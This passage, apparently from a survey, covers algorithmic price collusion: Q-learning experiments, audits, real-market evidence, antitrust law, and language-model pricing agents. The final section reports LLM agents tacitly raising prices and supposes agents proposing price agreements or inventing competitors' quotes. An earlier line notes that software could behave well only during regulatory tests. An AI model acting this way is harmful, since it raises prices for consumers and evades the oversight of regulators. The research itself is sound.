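The forced price cuts described in the last section are the main evidence for punishment. Calvano and colleagues also trained agents under 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed, and found that profits were higher where agents responded to a cut more harshly, with a correlation of 0.76. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because they measured harshness as the percentage by which the rival lowered its price, and a higher price has further to fall. Rivals that started at 1.62 cut by 4% to 8%, while rivals that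 started at 1.97 cut by 17% to 21%.

### A response to any disturbance

In an October 2026 audit, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso tested each step on their 1,024 trained pairs. They switched off learning and exploration, so each agent followed its finished table.

First they forced one agent to raise its price to the monopoly level. In 960 pairs the rival responded by lowering its price, on average from 1.78 to about 1.51, even though it gains customers from such a rise and has no obvious reason to punish it. Both prices then recovered, as they do after a price cut. Andréa Epivent and Xavier Lambin had already reported this behavior in the same market.

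Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, reply that such behavior is still genuine collusion. They point to the grim trigger, a textbook strategy in which a firm charges the high price until anyone departs from it, even by raising the price, and then competes forever. They concede that it is puzzling for agents to learn this by trial and error. The grim trigger is a counterexample to the claim in a review by Pai, Ramaswamy and Victoria (2025), *A Critique of Reinforcement-Learning Approaches to Collusion in Oligopoly*, that the pattern is incompatible with any rational collusive strategy. The agents' response could deter price cuts even though it is not aimed specifically at them.

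The return to high prices is also less informative than it seems. When both tables are fixed, each period's prices determine the next period's, so prices follow a fixed path from each of the 225 possible states to a steady price or a repeating cycle. In 914 of the 1,024 trained pairs, all 225 paths end at the same steady price or cycle, so these pairs will recover from any disturbance. Pairs of random tables also returned to their old prices 70% of the time, but they took about 14 periods, compared with five for the trained pairs. Training evidently made the return faster and more reliable.

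But a return to high prices from every starting point is not evidence against punishment either, as a simpler market shows. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, allowed only two prices, Nash and monopoly, which leaves 16 possible strategies per firm. One is to charge the high price if both firms charged the same price last time, and the low price otherwise. If both firms use this strategy, they return to the high price from any starting point, but after one firm undercuts the other, both first charge the low price once. This punishment makes undercutting unprofitable if the firms are patient enough.

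Den Boer and colleagues also found strategies that produce the same price pattern without reliably deterring price cuts. Suppose firms A and B both charge the low price after any period in which A charged the low price and B the high one, and charge the high price otherwise. If a researcher forces A to cut its price, A gains 0.030. Both firms then charge the low price for one period, which costs A 0.115, and return to the high price. This resembles punishment, but only A's cuts trigger it. B could charge the low price forever and earn 0.368 per period instead of 0.338, which the researcher would have discovered by forcing the cut on B. When den Boer and colleagues trained Q-learning agents in this market, only about 43% of runs ended in a collusive equilibrium, although both firms charged the high price about 75% of the time.

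Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched each agent with a scripted opponent that followed the grim trigger and started at a cooperative price. Within four periods, 77% of agents undercut it and set off permanent competition. The agents had never played against this opponent, so the result shows that they cannot recognize an unfamiliar threat, but not that their own partners' responses had no effect on them during training. The agents' tables were large enough to hold a punishment strategy, since the researchers wrote working ones by hand in tables of the same size.

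### A plan that beats the punishment

The argument depends on the claim that undercutting is unprofitable, which the audit confirms for a single cut. In 946 pairs, or 92%, the agent that made a one-period cut lost money. On average across all pairs, the cut earned 0.035 and reduced later profit by 0.208.

Instead of cutting its price once and returning to its old strategy, an agent could keep undercutting while its rival's price recovers, or settle on a different price altogether. If the rival's table is fixed, its responses are predictable, and dynamic programming can find the agent's best price in each of the 225 states. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that the best plan would raise an agent's discounted profit by 17.5% on average. Only 124 of the 2,048 agents were already playing a best reply, and both agents were doing so in only one pair.

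This is hard to reconcile with the original experiment, in which both agents played best replies in about half of the sessions and the average agent gave up only 0.2% of its possible profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting a trained agent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso think the earlier calculation considered changing only one price, after which the agent resumed its learned strategy. If so, both results can be true. But the 2020 paper describes its benchmark as the best response to the rival's final strategy, which should include plans that change more than one price. Recomputing both measures on the same tables would settle the question.

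Some of the gap comes from training. The audited agents trained for a fixed two million periods and restarted from random prices every 10,000 periods, while the original agents trained until their strategies were stable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso retrained five pairs in the original way, and the best plan still gained 10.4%. Five pairs is a very small sample, but that gain is far above 0.2%.

Agents miss these gains because they stop exploring. They make most of their random trials early, when the rival is also pricing almost at random, so their estimates of what follows a price cut partly reflect behaviour the rival has since abandoned. Once exploration fades, the agents see only high prices and the resulting profits. These profits match their estimates, so the agents have no reason to revise their estimates of what a price cut would bring. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium.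 In the audit's terms, deterrence is incomplete, because the collusion is genuine with respect to a single price cut but spurious with respect to the best plan.

The audit covers only tabular agents in one market, with 15 prices and a discount factor of 0.95. It does not explain why agents with a low discount factor price near the competitive level, which is perhaps the best remaining evidence for genuine collusion. Even that evidence is confounded, because changing the discount factor also changes how quickly the agents learn. Pai and colleagues think the evidence of punishment is even weaker for deep learning agents. They describe the responses in Friedrich and colleagues' airline market as mild and say that forced price cuts barely changed profits.

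If punishment keeps prices high, the remedy is to make price cuts more rewarding. In a 2023 study by Justin Johnson and co-authors, cited by Pai and colleagues, an online marketplace broke up collusion between Q-learning agents by giving more visibility to sellers that cut their prices. If deterrence is incomplete, longer experiments with low prices could also bring prices down, though a firm would have to be willing to pay for them. The firm could not calculate the best plan directly, because it cannot see its rival's table.

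### Agents with new partners

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next paired agents from different training runs, still with learning switched off. The collusion index fell from 0.669 to 0.134, equivalent to a drop in the average price from about 1.78 to 1.53. The index fell just as far when both agents came from pairs that had settled on the same price. Nicolas Eschenbaum, Filip Mellgren and Philipp Zahn had found a similar drop in 2022 with 20 possible prices. They attributed it to overfitting, meaning that each agent had adapted to the particular behavior of its training partner.

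Calvano and colleagues had run this test in 2020 with learning switched on. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of periods. The two results are closer than they look on their different indices, because the profit index would be about 0.22 if both firms steadily charged 1.53.

The original collusion could have been genuine even though it collapsed after rematching, because two firms can deter each other with strategies that make sense only against each other. Rematching does show that the arrangement breaks easily, so a new competitor or a replaced agent should bring prices down for a while. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) puts the recovery in earlier studies at roughly 40,000 rounds, which is about 14 months if firms reprice every 15 minutes. A regulator that relied on breaking up pairs would therefore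 have to do so repeatedly.

### Estimates that move together

Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza explain the high prices by what they call spontaneous coupling, which needs neither memory nor threats. Two agents repeatedly choose between a high and a low price. Each agent keeps one estimate per price and updates only the estimate for the price it has just charged.

Suppose both agents in the two-price market above consider only today's profit, have a learning rate of 0.1, and initially value the low price at 0.30 and the high price at 0.28. Both charge the low price and earn 0.223 each period, so over three periods their estimates for it fall to 0.292, 0.285 and 0.279. The high price now looks better to both agents, so they switch in the same period and earn 0.338 each.

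Each agent has in effect compared both agents charging the low price with both charging the high price. It has not learned that it would earn 0.368 by charging the low price alone. If one agent discovers this through a random trial, it starts to undercut and its rival soon follows. Both then earn less from the low price than they had estimated, and they drift back to the high price together. Calvano and colleagues explain that the agents can stay near the point where the two prices look equally good, because their estimates for the low price change faster than those for the high one.

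Coupling disappears when the agents explore more or start from neutral estimates. The remedy would therefore be for each firm's agent to explore more at random, independently of the others, so that their estimates stop moving in step. It is less clear that coupling explains the high prices in the standard experiment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest it might but did not test this, and agents without memory priced close to the competitive level in that market.

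### Prices the agent has stopped trying

John Asker and colleagues trained agents that also updated only their estimate for the price they had just charged, and that explored because their starting estimates of each price's profit were too high. Such an agent tries a price, lowers its estimate, and moves on to the next. A low price may do badly early on only because the rival is also charging a low price. If a higher price later earns as much as the agent estimated, the agent may never go back to the low one.

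Calvano and colleagues tested this in 2023 with two firms that sold identical products. Each unit cost 1 to make, and customers would pay up to 2. Agents without memory could not punish each other. Those with optimistic estimates still settled on prices far above cost, while those that explored at random nearly always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. With one period of memory, agents that explored at random also reached high prices, but only if they put enough weight on future profit. Agents with optimistic estimates did so even when they put almost no weight on it.

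Calvano and colleagues conclude that spurious collusion comes mainly from this kind of exploration, and that agents with random exploration, memory and patience collude genuinely. The experiment shows that optimistic estimates alone can keep prices high, but it does not rule out the problem the audit identified, where agents explore at random but stop before they have tested longer deviations against a settled rival.

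Asker and colleagues' remedy is counterfactual updating, described in the last section, in which agents revise their estimates for every price in every period. With it, agents that considered only today's profit set competitive prices. According to Calvano and colleagues, patient agents still learned genuine collusion, so the method removes accidental high prices more reliably than collusive ones. It also requires a model of demand, which may be wrong.

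### Demand models that leave out the rival

Many firms set prices by fitting a demand curve to their own past prices and sales instead of using Q-learning. They charge the price that looks most profitable and refit the curve as new sales come in. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (Baek, Farias and Wu, 2026) shows that this method can also raise prices, because the curve leaves out the rival's price.

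Suppose a firm's sales are 10 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price, and production costs nothing. The Nash price is 3.33 and the monopoly price is 5. If the two prices have always been equal, then each time the firm raised its price by 1, it lost two sales because of its own increase and gained one because of its rival's. The firm sees only the net loss of one sale, so it estimates that sales = 10 − price and charges 5, the monopoly price. If the two prices had varied independently, the firm would have estimated its customers' sensitivity correctly, and it would have found the Nash price most profitable when its rival also charged that price.

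The prices can become correlated without any coordination. In the model, each firm first charges random prices independently around its own average, then sets prices using its fitted curve. If the averages are fairly similar and all lie on the same side of the Nash price, the firms' prices move in the same direction when they switch. This makes customers look less sensitive to price in every firm's data, which raises the next prices, and the correlation never fades. Baek and colleagues prove that when all firms start with the same average, make only small experiments and then price for a long time, they end at the monopoly price if that average was below the Nash price or above the monopoly price. If it was between the two, they stay where they started. Simulations based on apartment rents in Greater Boston produced prices above the competitive benchmark fairly quickly.

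The firms in this model experiment once and then stop, whereas the sellers in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) keep adding random variation to their prices. If that variation shrinks over time, sellers that ignore their rivals can end up near the competitive price, near the monopoly price or in between, even with identical settings. If it does not shrink, prices become competitive, but the experiments keep costing the sellers money.

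Two firms stuck near the monopoly price earn more than they would under competition, so they have no obvious reason to experiment more. Wu and Zeevi answer that the seller whose prices vary most learns the most about demand while the others fall behind, so each has a reason to vary its prices more than the rest. Once all of them experiment heavily, a seller gains by including its rivals' prices in its model, whatever the others do. In the only equilibrium, every seller does this and prices are competitive. This is reassuring about the long run if firms can see their rivals' prices and are free to change their software, but it applies less to a landlord who buys a pricing system and leaves it alone.

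The remedy for this error is to include rivals' prices in the model or to keep experimenting independently. This conflicts with the remedy for punishment, which would be to hide rivals' prices so that agents cannot detect a cut. Hiding prices could make this error more common. Eschenbaum and co-authors also found that agents whose state included only their own last price kept colluding after a change of partner. A regulator would therefore need to know which kind of software firms use before restricting their access to price data.

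### Firms that choose their agents

Most of these experiments assume that rival firms start training the same algorithm at the same moment and train it together. In the June 2026 version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues argue that this much synchronization would probably require an explicit cartel agreement. They also object that collusion arrives too late to matter. At a discount factor of 0.95, profits after the first 165 periods make up less than 0.1% of the discounted total the agents try to maximize, yet learning takes hundreds of thousands of periods.

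The discount factor is a setting of the algorithm and may not match how the firm itself values future profit, which weakens the timing objection. For a firm that reprices hourly, a discount factor of 0.95 would make a profit tomorrow worth only 29% of the same profit today. However, when den Boer and colleagues moved the discount factor toward 1 in the two-price market, collusive equilibria disappeared.

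Luo and colleagues addressed the synchronization objection by letting firms choose their agents. They trained 500 pairs of Q-learning agents and grouped the agents by how well they did with their training partner and how well they held up against an opponent that tried to exploit them. Each firm then picked a type of agent and a learning rate, and the agents kept learning against an unfamiliar rival for 10,000 rounds, or about three months if prices are updated every 15 minutes. The researchers looked for equilibria, in which neither firm would gain by changing its own choice.

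When both firms had a cost of 1, one equilibrium was for each to pick an agent that had colluded well in training and let it learn quickly, which gave a profit index of about 0.7. In another equilibrium, firms chose at random among three options, and the index was about 0.5. Firms that choose separately and rationally can therefore still collude. The fast learning is probably due partly to the starting values, which the researchers had rescaled to match the profits of successful collusion. When firms could also pick agents with lower starting values, they did, and collusion fell.

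The result also depended on costs. When both firms had a cost of 0.8, the only equilibrium without random choice was for both to pick slow-learning agents from the least collusive group. When one firm had a cost of 1 and the other 0.8, collusion did not last. The lower-cost firm did better with an agent that competed, and its rival could do little to prevent this. Calvano and colleagues had found a profit index of 0.76 with a much larger cost difference, but in their experiment both firms had to use the same algorithm.

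Agents that had trained together did best, with an index above 0.8 and almost no further learning. Luo and colleagues suggest that this lack of adaptation could help investigators spot prior coordination. A ban on joint training would remove these cases, but judging by the equal-cost results, separately trained agents could still keep more than half of the collusive profit.

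## Collusion in real markets: evidence, law and audits

In a simulated market, researchers can inspect both agents' tables and force one agent to cut its price. In a real market, they see the prices and sometimes the costs or sales, but they seldom know which software a seller uses or whether it learns. They can show that prices rose after sellers automated pricing, but without this information it is much harder to show why.

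### German petrol stations

German petrol stations must disclose their prices, so researchers have detailed price records for every station in the country. Pricing software that learns became widely available there in 2017. One product, Pricecast Fuel from the Danish firm a2i Systems, trains on past sales, rivals' prices and conditions such as the weather, then adjusts as new sales come in.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how margins, the gap between the pump price and the wholesale price, changed. They did not know which stations had bought software, so they inferred it from abrupt shifts in a station's pricing, such as more price changes per day or faster reactions to rivals. Most of these shifts happened around the time the software became available.

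A station that buys software may also have a better manager or face a change in local demand, and either could affect its margin. The researchers therefore based their estimates on the share of each brand's stations that seemed to have adopted the software. A high share suggests that the brand's headquarters backed it, and that decision should not depend on conditions at any single station.

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, they rose only if every station had adopted. Estimates of the increase changed as the work developed. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) gave the first estimates in an early version of the paper, and Clark and Ershov (2023) summarized later ones in an article with the same title.

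| | 2020 version | 2023 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Test for adoption | Two of three signs within eight weeks | Two of four signs within four weeks |
| Stations counted as adopters | About 30% | About 20% |
| Rise in adopters' margins | 9% | 15% |
| Rise where all stations adopted | 28% (two-station markets) | Almost 40% (two or three stations) |

Fewer stations counted as adopters under the stricter test, and the estimated effect was larger, perhaps because the looser test had counted some ordinary stations as adopters. In the 2020 version, the 28% increase amounted to 2.2 cents per litre. A second set of estimates, based on local broadband quality instead of the brand's decision, was about five times as large, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

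Several details point to weaker competition as the cause. If better demand forecasts had raised margins, stations with no local rivals should have benefited too, but their margins did not change significantly. Where only one of two stations adopted the software, average margins in the market did not change either. Where both did, margins started to rise only about a year later, as one would expect if the software had to learn. Clark and Ershov also report that in markets where all stations had adopted, a station became more likely to respond to a rival's price cut by immediately cutting its own price. This could be punishment, though a competitive station with faster software would also match price cuts sooner.

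Nobody outside the firms knows whether the stations in a given market used the same product. Harrington (2024), who studies rivals that buy pricing from one outside developer, cites the German result in connection with a2i's software. If neighboring stations did share a vendor, common data or settings could explain the result without separate agents learning to collude. Clark and Ershov recommend a census of the software to find out.

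In *Pricing Algorithms*, Friberg had this information for Swedish petrol stations from 2021 to 2023. Only a handful used AI. They changed prices far more often after adopting it, and their margins were somewhat lower on average. With so few adopters, few local markets can have had AI at every station, so the Swedish result does not contradict the German one.

### Repricing tools on Amazon

Many independent sellers on Amazon use repricing tools, which automatically adjust prices in response to rivals. In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Leon Musolff found that sellers who started using one cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. But the sellers chose when to adopt the tools, and some may have done so because competition was already getting tougher.

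The companies that sell these tools also developed "resetting" strategies to escape the price wars. Suppose two sellers undercut each other from 20 down to 15, and at a set hour one of them raises its price back to 20. If the other seller's tool is set to stay 10 cents below its rival, it moves up to 19.90, and the undercutting starts again. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, prices eventually rose by 11.4% after a seller adopted such a strategy.

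This resembles the Edgeworth cycles in Klein's experiment, except that a person designed the jump. The pattern does not require a learning agent, and Musolff could observe it without seeing any code. Such cycles were rare in the data. Musolff's model predicts that if sellers choose their tools strategically, the average price over a cycle will be the monopoly price.

According to The Sling, a commentary site on competition policy, repricers advertise that they "look to raise prices 24/7" once a seller has won the Buy Box, the default offer on a product page. The tools do not obviously share confidential data between sellers, so the legal arguments against shared pricing software may not apply to them.

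*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports that greater use of algorithms on Amazon was associated with lower prices, relative to other products, where shoppers found it hard to search. One explanation is that agents that also bid for advertisements can learn to bid less against each other, which lowers sellers' costs.

### When one seller reacts faster

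Prices can also rise because one seller reprices faster than another. Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied online drug retailers that update prices at different speeds. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), they found that all sellers' prices rise when only some adopt faster pricing technology.

The two firms from the last section show how this can happen. Each has no costs and sells 10 − 2 × its own price + its rival's price. If they set prices at the same moment, each charges 3.33 and earns 22.22. Suppose instead that one reprices every hour and the other once a week. The slow firm knows that its rival will respond to its price, so it gains less from a price cut and earns the most by charging 3.57. The fast firm's most profitable response is 3.39. The slow firm then earns 22.32 and the fast one 23.02, so both earn more than before, and their customers pay higher prices.

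Neither firm punishes the other, and the faster one charges the price that earns it the most. Researchers can measure how often a seller updates its prices without access to its code, but they need a model like this one to estimate what prices would be if all sellers updated equally often. MacKay and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* that this effect is in some ways a greater threat than collusion, because a single firm with better software can start it.

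### Agreements and shared vendors

Competition law clearly covers people who agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement. In 2015, David Topkins, an online poster seller, agreed to plead guilty in the US to fixing prices with rivals on Amazon. The sellers had used pricing software to keep to their agreement. A year later, the UK competition authority fined another poster seller, Trod, for a similar agreement. According to Clark and Ershov, competition authorities see no need for new laws in such cases.

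The law is less clear when rivals use the same vendor's software. Even if the rivals never talk, the vendor can pool their private data and steer all their prices. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement. The best-known case concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department alleged in 2024 that landlords used it to share confidential information and align their rents. RealPage denies breaking the law. It has settled with the Justice Department and some private plaintiffs, but other cases continue.

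In June 2026, California drivers sued Kalibrate, a British maker of fuel-pricing software, together with gas station operators including Marathon, Circle K, BP and Walmart. According to ABC News' *AI is helping gas stations collude to raise California fuel prices* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that stations hand over their pricing decisions along with private cost and volume data, and that the software discourages undercutting by warning of a "downward spiral". They also claim that a "restoration" tool helps nearly all stations in an area raise prices together. According to the complaint, the defendants operate more than 1,700 stations in the state. The defendants did not immediately comment, and no court has yet decided whether the claims are true.

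Claims Journal's *AI Pricing Lawsuit Against McDonald's Raises New Antitrust Questions* (2026) describes an October 2026 suit over pricing within a single brand. The suit alleges that McDonald's pressures its franchisees, who own about 95% of its US restaurants, to follow a "pricing engine" or risk losing their franchises. McDonald's replies that franchisees set their own prices and that AI does not set the price of any menu item. Daniel Francis, who teaches antitrust law at New York University, doubts that the restaurants compete with one another, because he sees other chains as their real rivals. If he is right, coordination among the restaurants may not reduce competition.

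US appeals courts disagree about how strongly competitors' use of the same pricing software suggests collusion. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit against Las Vegas hotels, holding that the hotels' use of the same price-recommendation software while room rates rose was not enough to support the claim. In July 2026 the Third Circuit revived a similar suit against casino hotels in Atlantic City. Plaintiffs keep bringing new cases. Law360's *Airlines Hit With Broad Antitrust Suit Over Price Info Exchange* reports allegations that major US airlines kept fares high by sharing pricing data through a common hub.

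### Why independent agents strain the law

Suppose two shops share no vendor or data and have made no agreement, but their separately trained agents both end up charging high prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, describe how American courts came to require an agreement for collusion to be illegal. Some rulings in the 1930s and 1940s had found illegal collusion without one, but in 1993 the Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". Plaintiffs who rely on indirect evidence of a conspiracy must show something besides similar prices that suggests the firms did not act independently.

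Courts had practical reasons for this rule. From the outside, tacit collusion looks much like ordinary business decisions that take rivals into account. It is also hard to forbid. In a 1988 case, Judge Stephen Breyer asked how a court could order a firm to set prices without considering how its competitors would react.

Pricing agents weaken the first reason, because a regulator can examine a program but not a manager's mind. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could identify and ban pricing rules that make collusion likely. But Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, points out that the source code of a Q-learning agent contains no intent to collude, because the agent learns its strategy later. Even the learned strategy may not show whether the agents are colluding, since economists with complete access to the tables in the standard experiment still disagree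 about whether the agents punish each other.

A regulator could instead test agents on artificial market data. Hartline, Long and Zhang object that nobody can test more than a tiny share of the possible inputs. A firm could also program its agent to behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen did with its diesel engines.

European law is somewhat broader, because Article 101 of the EU treaty covers "concerted practices" as well as agreements, and UK law uses similar terms. In 2016 the EU's highest court ruled that travel agencies on a shared booking system could be liable for a discount cap announced through it, if they knew about the message and did not distance themselves from it. Liability still requires some form of contact, and firms may adapt to what they see their rivals doing. Germany's Monopoly Commission in 2018 and a UK expert panel in 2019 both wanted more evidence before changing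 the law. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines make a firm responsible for the prices its algorithm sets, but they do not treat separate learning as an agreement. No well-known US, EU or UK ruling has gone against firms only because their agents independently learned to set high prices.

### California's AB 325 and other new rules

California's Assembly Bill 325, which amended the state's antitrust law, the Cartwright Act, took effect in January 2026. It defines a common pricing algorithm as any method used by two or more persons that relies on competitor data to recommend, align, stabilize, set or otherwise influence a price or commercial term. The data need not be confidential.

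AB 325 prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, and coercing another business into adopting the prices it recommends. Using one is not illegal in itself. The bill also makes it easier to bring a case, because plaintiffs must allege a plausible conspiracy but not facts that tend to rule out independent action. Popular Information's *Gas stations are using AI to inflate prices, new lawsuit alleges* shows how closely the Kalibrate complaint follows the statute's definition. The plaintiffs sued only under the Cartwright Act, whereas earlier cases relied mainly on federal law, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *California's New Algorithmic Pricing Law Is Focus of Gas Station Antitrust Lawsuit*.

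AB 325 therefore applies to cartels that use software and makes it easier to challenge rivals who share a vendor. It would not normally apply to two shops that each built their own agent, because they don't share an algorithm.

San Francisco banned automated rent-setting in 2024. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) criticize the ban in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* because it also excludes software that would increase competition. New York State barred landlords from using algorithmic pricing tools, but a federal judge blocked that law in September 2026, ruling that the state could not prohibit "normal commercial conduct just because it is facilitated by software."

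### An audit based on regret

A regulator could avoid the question of agreement by asking whether a seller passed up profits that a competitive seller would have found. Hartline, Long and Zhang proposed an audit that does this from one seller's records, and Hartline, Wang and Zhang refined it. The auditor needs the prices the seller posted, the sales at those prices, and the probability with which the seller chose each price. The seller's regret is the extra profit per round that it could have earned by replacing each price it used with a better one:

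regret = sum over all prices used of [share of rounds at that price × (highest average profit it could have earned in those rounds with a different price − average profit it earned)]

If no replacement would have helped, that part of the sum is zero.

An example comes from their own simulation. Each visitor values each of two sellers' products at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the better deal, if either is worth its price. Seller A has a unit cost of 0.1 and seller B has a unit cost of 0.2. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55, but two Q-learning agents without memory usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65. With B at 0.65, A's options are as follows:

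| A's price | Share of visitors who buy from A | A's profit per visitor at a cost of 0.1 | A's profit per visitor at a cost of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 43.9% | 0.176 | 0.088 |
| 0.55 | 38.9% | 0.175 | 0.097 |
| 0.60 | 33.9% | 0.169 | 0.102 |
| 0.65 | 28.9% | 0.159 | 0.101 |

At its true cost of 0.1, A earns 0.169 by charging 0.60 and could have earned 0.176 by charging 0.50. If it nearly always charges 0.60, its regret is about 0.006 per visitor, or nearly 4% of its profit.

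The auditor cannot see this table, so it has to estimate it from A's experiments. If A posted 0.50 in a random 10% of rounds, the auditor multiplies A's sales in those rounds by ten to estimate what A would have sold by always charging 0.50. For prices that A never posted, the refined audit assumes the highest possible sales. If A tried 0.50 but not 0.55, the auditor assumes that 0.55 would have sold just as well as 0.50, which raises the estimated profit at 0.55 from 0.175 to 0.197. If A never charged less than 0.60, the auditor assumes that every visitor would have bought at 0.55. A seller that does not experiment will therefore fail the audit, even if it is competitive.

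Hartline, Long and Zhang chose this measure over the more common comparison with the best single price. Suppose a hotel charges 100 on weekdays and 150 on weekends. It could earn more by cutting the weekend price to 130, but not by charging any single price all week. The hotel therefore has no regret under the common measure, but their measure counts the lost weekend profit as regret. Hartline, Wang and Zhang prove that one seller can manipulate many standard learning algorithms into charging high prices for a substantial share of the time, while both sellers' regret against the best single price shrinks toward zero.

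In the standard experiment, a firm that undercut for a single round would earn 0.032 more, or about 10% of its profit. This regret is the same whether the collusion is genuine or spurious, so the audit does not depend on why prices are high.

This is also the main weakness of the audit. It compares profits one round at a time, so passing it effectively requires a seller to ignore its rivals' reactions, which Breyer thought a court could not order. A seller that avoids discounts because customers would expect them later would also show regret, even though it has done nothing to weaken competition. And some harm produces very little regret. In the earlier example, the slow firm earned 22.32 and could have earned only 0.10 more given its rival's price, and the fast firm would have no regret at all.

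### When the auditor does not know the seller's cost

A high price can mean weak competition or high costs. Because an auditor usually knows only a range of plausible costs, a seller passes if its regret is low at any cost in that range. The last column of the table shows that if A's cost were 0.3, 0.60 would be its best price among the four, so its regret would be zero.

In the simulation, seller A also failed the audit at its true cost but passed when higher costs were allowed. Hartline, Wang and Zhang estimated its regret at about 0.012 at its true cost, twice their example threshold of 0.006, and at 0.003 when they allowed costs as high as 0.3. The agent did not need to lie about its cost, because the prices it had learned happened to look competitive for a firm with higher costs. Even with a perfect estimate of demand, the audit could still pass such a seller.

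Hartline, Wang and Zhang therefore suggest combining two approaches from American law. Failing the audit could be a per se offense, meaning it is illegal whatever its effects. Courts could decide which costs are plausible under the rule of reason, which requires them to examine the circumstances. Vendors could also record the costs that sellers enter into their software.

The audit may also need a very large amount of data. Suppose a seller uses four prices up to 0.65, posts each at least 10% of the time, and faces the 0.006 threshold. For 95% confidence in the verdict, the formula in the paper requires about 1.2 billion rounds. The formula assumes the worst possible pattern of demand, so a real audit might need far fewer. Still, Hartline, Wang and Zhang accept that the method is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales, which excludes most shops and petrol stations.

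*Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (2026) proposes an audit that requires access to firms' pricing policies but no information about costs, demand or past prices. The auditor freezes the policies and records what each firm would charge after every possible combination of prices. The results form a map of how prices move from one combination to the next. Among Q-learning agents, collusive profits correlated strongly with the number of routes through the map's busiest point and with the number of points that lead directly to the prices where the agents settle. These correlations may not hold for other software. The method would also be harder to apply to agents that keep learning, because their map keeps changing.

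### Rewarding price cuts and disrupting pairs

Without having to prove collusion, an online marketplace can make it less attractive by giving more visibility to sellers that cut their prices, as Justin Johnson and co-authors suggest. In the standard market, cutting from the monopoly price to 1.60 earns a firm 0.070, less than the 0.114 it would lose in a one-period price war. If the marketplace showed shoppers only the cheaper product, the cut would earn 0.162, and a one-period price war would no longer deter it.

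Rivals could respond with a longer price war, which the rule could make more damaging because each seller would have to be the cheapest to be seen at all. In their simulations, Johnson and co-authors found that a marketplace may need to consider past behavior and treat sellers unequally, for example by continuing to favor the seller that cut its price first even after a rival matches it. This protects that seller from retaliation, but shoppers may see fewer products. Sellers could also exploit a rule based only on the current price by winning the Buy Box and then raising the price, a tactic that repricers advertise on Amazon.

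Marketplaces may not want lower prices, since many earn a percentage of each sale. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* suggests that, where algorithms benefit both sellers and consumers, a platform could adjust its commission to raise its profit without removing those benefits. Petrol stations and landlords often don't operate through a marketplace that could impose such rules.

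Regulators could also try to disrupt established pairs of agents by requiring firms to retrain or replace them periodically, since Q-learning agents price more competitively with new partners. If the German software took about a year to learn to keep prices high, a yearly reset might have prevented much of the increase. But it would erase what the software had learned about demand. If neighboring stations shared a vendor's data or settings, their new agents could soon return to the old prices. A reset would not address programmed price jumps on Amazon or differences in repricing speed, because neither depends on agents having adapted to each other.

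## Language model agents that set prices and run shops

A Q-learning agent starts with an uninformative table and may need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach a high price, whereas a language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about business. The model's developer trains it to predict text and then uses reinforcement learning to improve it at other tasks, such as writing code. This training is usually over by the time a firm lets the model set prices, so the model's weights stay fixed and only its input changes: the firm's instructions, a record of recent prices and sales, and any notes the model has written for itself.

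Some failures can therefore appear on the first day. Two agents can open at a high price and leave it there. An agent with an email account can propose a price agreement to a rival, make up a competitor's quote, or let a customer talk it into giving away stock. Recent history can also shape an agent's behavior, partly as training does. When Luo and colleagues gave language models a history of earlier pricing games, the agents with more collusive histories tended to keep colluding or return to collusion, even after an opponent had exploited them.

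### High prices within a month

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer ran the first well-known experiment of this kind in 2024. As Lee recounts, they put GPT-4 agents into the standard two-firm market for 300 periods and told them in plain English to maximize long-run profit. Each agent saw recent prices and its own short notes. Without communicating, the agents quickly reached prices above the Nash level. The agents often wrote in their notes that they feared price wars. Each agent rereads its notes in the next period, so one such remark can discourage undercutting for a long time.

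Seemingly harmless changes to the wording of the instructions changed how much prices rose. A firm could therefore raise its prices by rephrasing a sentence, without intending to collude.

Lee's own study, from October 2026, examines competition between firms that use different models. Four firms compete in the standard market, where the Nash price for four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Each firm uses the cheapest model from one of four developers, with reasoning set to the minimum: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or DeepSeek Flash. Each agent sees the last 20 periods and writes itself a plan and an insight of up to 40 words each. It never sees the demand formula, and its instructions don't mention rivals' strategies. Lee ran each combination of models 20 times for 200 periods and measured the last 50.

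| Firms in the market | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| 4 Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| 4 DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| 4 GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 2 Gemini, 2 Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
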